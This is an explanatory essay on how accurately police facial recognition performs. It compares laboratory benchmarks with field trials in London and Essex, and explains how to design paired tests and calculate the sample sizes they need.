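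*MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that University of Essex researchers observed six London trials of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition system, in Soho, Romford and Stratford, and found only eight correct matches out of 42. The Metropolitan Police, which had commissioned the research, attacked the findings. Silicon UK reported that the force's own figure for the error rate was 0.1 percent.

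These figures could both be correct. The researchers calculated false alerts as a share of all alerts, while 0.1 percent is plausible as a share of everyone who walked past. When few passers-by are on the watchlist, most alerts can be wrong even if the rate of false alerts per person is low. The table shows this for an invented crowd of 30,000 people, with ten on the watchlist. The rates for both versions of the software come from Mansfield.

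| | Earlier software | 2022 software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of watchlisted people identified | 72% | 89% |
| False alerts per passer-by | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Correct alerts | 7 | 9 |
| False alerts | 30 | 5 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 19% | 64% |

With the earlier software, 19 percent of alerts are correct, the same share as in the London trials. If 100 of the 30,000 people were on the watchlist, about 71 percent of the same software's alerts would be correct. The share of correct alerts depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist walk past, so comparing 19 percent with 89 percent is a poor way to measure how much the software improved. Some of the other 34 London alerts may also have been correct but impossible to confirm.

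A report should include both the share of alerts that are correct and the share of watchlisted people identified, because the first matters to a person the police stop and the second to a force trying to find a missing child.

### One product, two very different results

The widest recent gap between two tests is for Corsight's software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used the footage and volunteers from the 2022 study. At a threshold of 55 on Corsight's scale, the software identified people on 89.3 percent of their walks. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate of false alerts was 1 in 5,700.

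Researchers from the University of Cambridge tested the technology during live Essex Police deployments. They had 188 actors walk past cameras on marked police vans in Chelmsford, according to Wilding and Booth in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. At the same threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7 percent of the people on the watchlist, Biometric Update reports. False matches were rare in this test too.

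The threshold can't explain the difference. In the laboratory's test, raising it from 45 to 63 lowered the identification rate only from 94 to 83 percent. The rate also varied between the five deployments, from 84 to 93 percent, but 51 percent is far below that range. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because one test included 188 people and the other 401.

The remaining possible explanation is the set-up. The laboratory ran the software on recordings made on sunny summer days by two other police forces' cameras, whereas in Chelmsford the system processed live video from Essex's own cameras. Camera height, distance, light, the stored photographs and the version of the software may also have differed. Without a test that changes one of these at a time, we can't say which mattered most.

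ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the county's ethics advisers recommended a joint conversation with both research teams to find out why the results differed. This was good advice, since averaging the two figures would produce a rate that neither test supports. The laboratory's figure is useful for comparing Corsight with NEC, because both ran on the same footage. For an estimate of how many wanted people the vans in Essex would miss, the Chelmsford test is the better guide.

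Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) concludes that both studies showed a high level of performance. That is fair for false alerts but generous for a system that missed half of the people it was meant to find. The force is right that no single figure can describe such a system's accuracy, and that both studies found that the surroundings had an effect.

Records from police use cannot show whether a system is less accurate in use than reported. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) lists 76 Essex deployments in which cameras scanned about 2.6 million faces, producing 350 correct alerts and only four false ones. But nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without an alert. The records are consistent with the system identifying 89 percent of the watchlisted people who passed, which would mean about 43 misses, or 50.7 percent, which would mean about 340.

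After a pause and changes to the software, the force carried out another 22 deployments with 173 alerts and no false matches, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. That is encouraging, but a true error rate of up to about 1.7 percent of alerts would still be consistent with this result, which also doesn't show how often the system missed people it should have flagged.

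### How far benchmark gains carry over

Developers and police forces argue that better benchmark scores lead to better systems. In *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), the Security Industry Association, a trade group, questions whether science supports the claim that the technology is inaccurate. Good evidence supports part of this case. NIST's test photographs are not public, so developers can't simply train on them. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, NIST found that search accuracy improved twentyfold between 2014 and 2018, and many leading academic networks also do well in its tests.

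The London results are consistent with this. Between the earlier trials and 2022, identification rose from 72 to 89 percent, and false alerts fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,000, even though the later estimate assumes a larger watchlist. Better software is the most likely reason, although the streets and volunteers also differed. Newer networks also performed better than older ones on masks, screams and printed snoods.

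Policing Insight adds that human observers make far more mistakes than software on the same kinds of task. This matters if the alternative is an officer with a sheet of photographs, but a buyer can't use it to estimate how often the software will fail on a particular street.

By contrast, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue in *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* that benchmark pictures are too clean, that test databases are smaller than some in use, and that the people in them do not represent the public. Only 14 percent of the pictures in NIST's dataset come from service-desk webcams, and even those are easier to match than street video. The three also note that the British laboratory's test had few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12.

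The criticism of the pictures is well founded, since the same software, tested on the same volunteers, scored 100 percent on stills and 89 percent on video. The eight confirmed London matches are weaker evidence, because those trials involved older software and the figure depends on how many wanted people were in the crowd.

A better benchmark score seems to be a good sign that accuracy in use has also improved, but a poor guide to how high that accuracy is. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), the police forces in London and South Wales knew from NIST's results that their algorithm performed well, and then commissioned the street test to see how well it performed in operation.

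A similar gap appeared in general image classification. By 2019, networks did very well on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs from the internet. Researchers then built ObjectNet, with photographs of household objects at odd angles and in unusual places, such as a chair on its side. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that one network had misclassified, and another network classified about 2 percent of them correctly. Later models regained most of the lost accuracy on both sets.

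ObjectNet deliberately varied the angle and background, so the drop in accuracy shows the effect of those changes. ImageNet-A kept only photographs that were misclassified, so its figure shows that hard photographs exist, but not how common they are. A video of somebody defeating a face check with a grimace has the same limitation if they recorded 50 attempts and posted only the one that worked.

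### Designing a paired test

A tester can measure the effect of a scarf, a shadow or a grimace by photographing the same volunteers with and without it. The volunteers should resemble the system's users in age, skin tone and other relevant ways, and the photographs should be taken with the camera used at the real site, at the same distance and in the same light. For a recognition system, the stored photographs used in the test should be about as old as those in the real database.

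Each person also needs at least two ordinary photographs, taken a few minutes apart, because scores can vary even without a change, as they did in the experiment with the green laser. Taking the pictures in a random order helps too, because people relax or tire during a session and the daylight changes.

Before looking at any results, the tester should use photographs of people who are not in the test to fix the software version, the detector's settings and the threshold. The test then runs the whole system, from the camera to the decision. The results must include any photograph in which the software finds no face.

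Suppose a system recognises 200 people from one ordinary photograph of each, and each person then poses for four more. The table gives invented results. A photograph counts as a flip if the system finds no face or rejects the match.

| Second photograph | No face found | Match rejected | Flip rate | 95% interval | Average change in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 4 | 2% | 0.8–5.0% | −0.01 |
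| Smile | 0 | 6 | 3% | 1.4–6.4% | −0.03 |
| Side light | 4 | 12 | 8% | 5.0–12.6% | −0.08 |
| Scarf | 20 | 40 | 30% | 24.1–36.7% | −0.21 |

The smile's flip rate is barely above that of a second ordinary photograph, so this test gives no good evidence that smiling causes errors. Smiling lowers the similarity a little, which could matter at a stricter threshold. The scarf causes many more errors. Leaving out the 20 missing faces would lower the FNMR from 30 percent to 22 percent. The average change in similarity also excludes them because they have no score.

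Reporting the result for each condition lets a system's owner calculate a weighted average for their own site. A ski resort, for example, would give the scarf result a large weight. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real-world conditions* describes a trade test organised this way, with separate rankings for camera angle, accessories, groups and lighting. The test found significant differences between vendors' claims and their products' accuracy.

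The worst condition is worth reporting separately, but chance can inflate its measured flip rate. If a tester tries ten changes on 100 people and each change has a true flip rate of 5 percent, at least one will show a rate of 8 percent or more about three times in four, assuming the results are independent. Retesting the worst condition on new volunteers gives a fairer estimate.

Testing a recognition system only on pairs of photographs of the same person measures one of its two kinds of error, missed matches. To measure false matches, the tester should also compare photographs of different people under each change in expression, shadow or props, since the software can mistake one masked stranger for another. A test of an age check likewise needs volunteers both above and below the age limit.

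Some buyers cannot afford such a test. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (Knott, Serna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a quick way to benchmark one-to-one face verification without labelling photographs by hand, starting from approximate labels such as the names in web search results. This could help a buyer rule out weak products, but it would not isolate the effect of a scarf, because web photographs of one person differ in many ways at once.

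### How many people a test needs

Small groups give very uncertain flip rates. The table shows 95 percent intervals for observed rates of 5 and 10 percent.

| People tested | Interval if 5% flip | Interval if 10% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4–16.5% | 4.0–23.1% |
| 200 | 2.7–9.0% | 6.6–14.9% |
| 400 | 3.3–7.6% | 7.4–13.3% |

With 40 people, the difference between 5 and 10 percent is only two flips. To compare two separate groups with true flip rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a tester needs about

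$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

people in each. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, the result is 432 people per group, or 864 in total.

Testing the milder and stronger changes on the same people can reduce the number of people needed. About 150 are enough if everyone whose result flips with the milder change also flips with the stronger one, but about 430 are needed if the two sets of flips are unrelated. Checking only whether a single system's flip rate is above a fixed limit of 5 percent takes about 185 people when the true rate is 10 percent.

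All these numbers include only people whom the system classified correctly before the change, since only a correct answer can become wrong. If the system is right for 90 percent of ordinary photographs, a comparison that needs 432 such people per group has to start with 480 per group.

Adding people to a test improves its accuracy estimate more than adding photographs of the same people. The National Physical Laboratory reports a result of 89.3 percent for Corsight, with a standard error of 0.9 points, based on 3,988 walks by 401 people. If all the walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. The repeated walks therefore gave only as much information as about 1,200 independent ones. A tester who plans to take 4,000 photographs would usually learn more from photographing 1,000 people four times each than 400 people ten times each.
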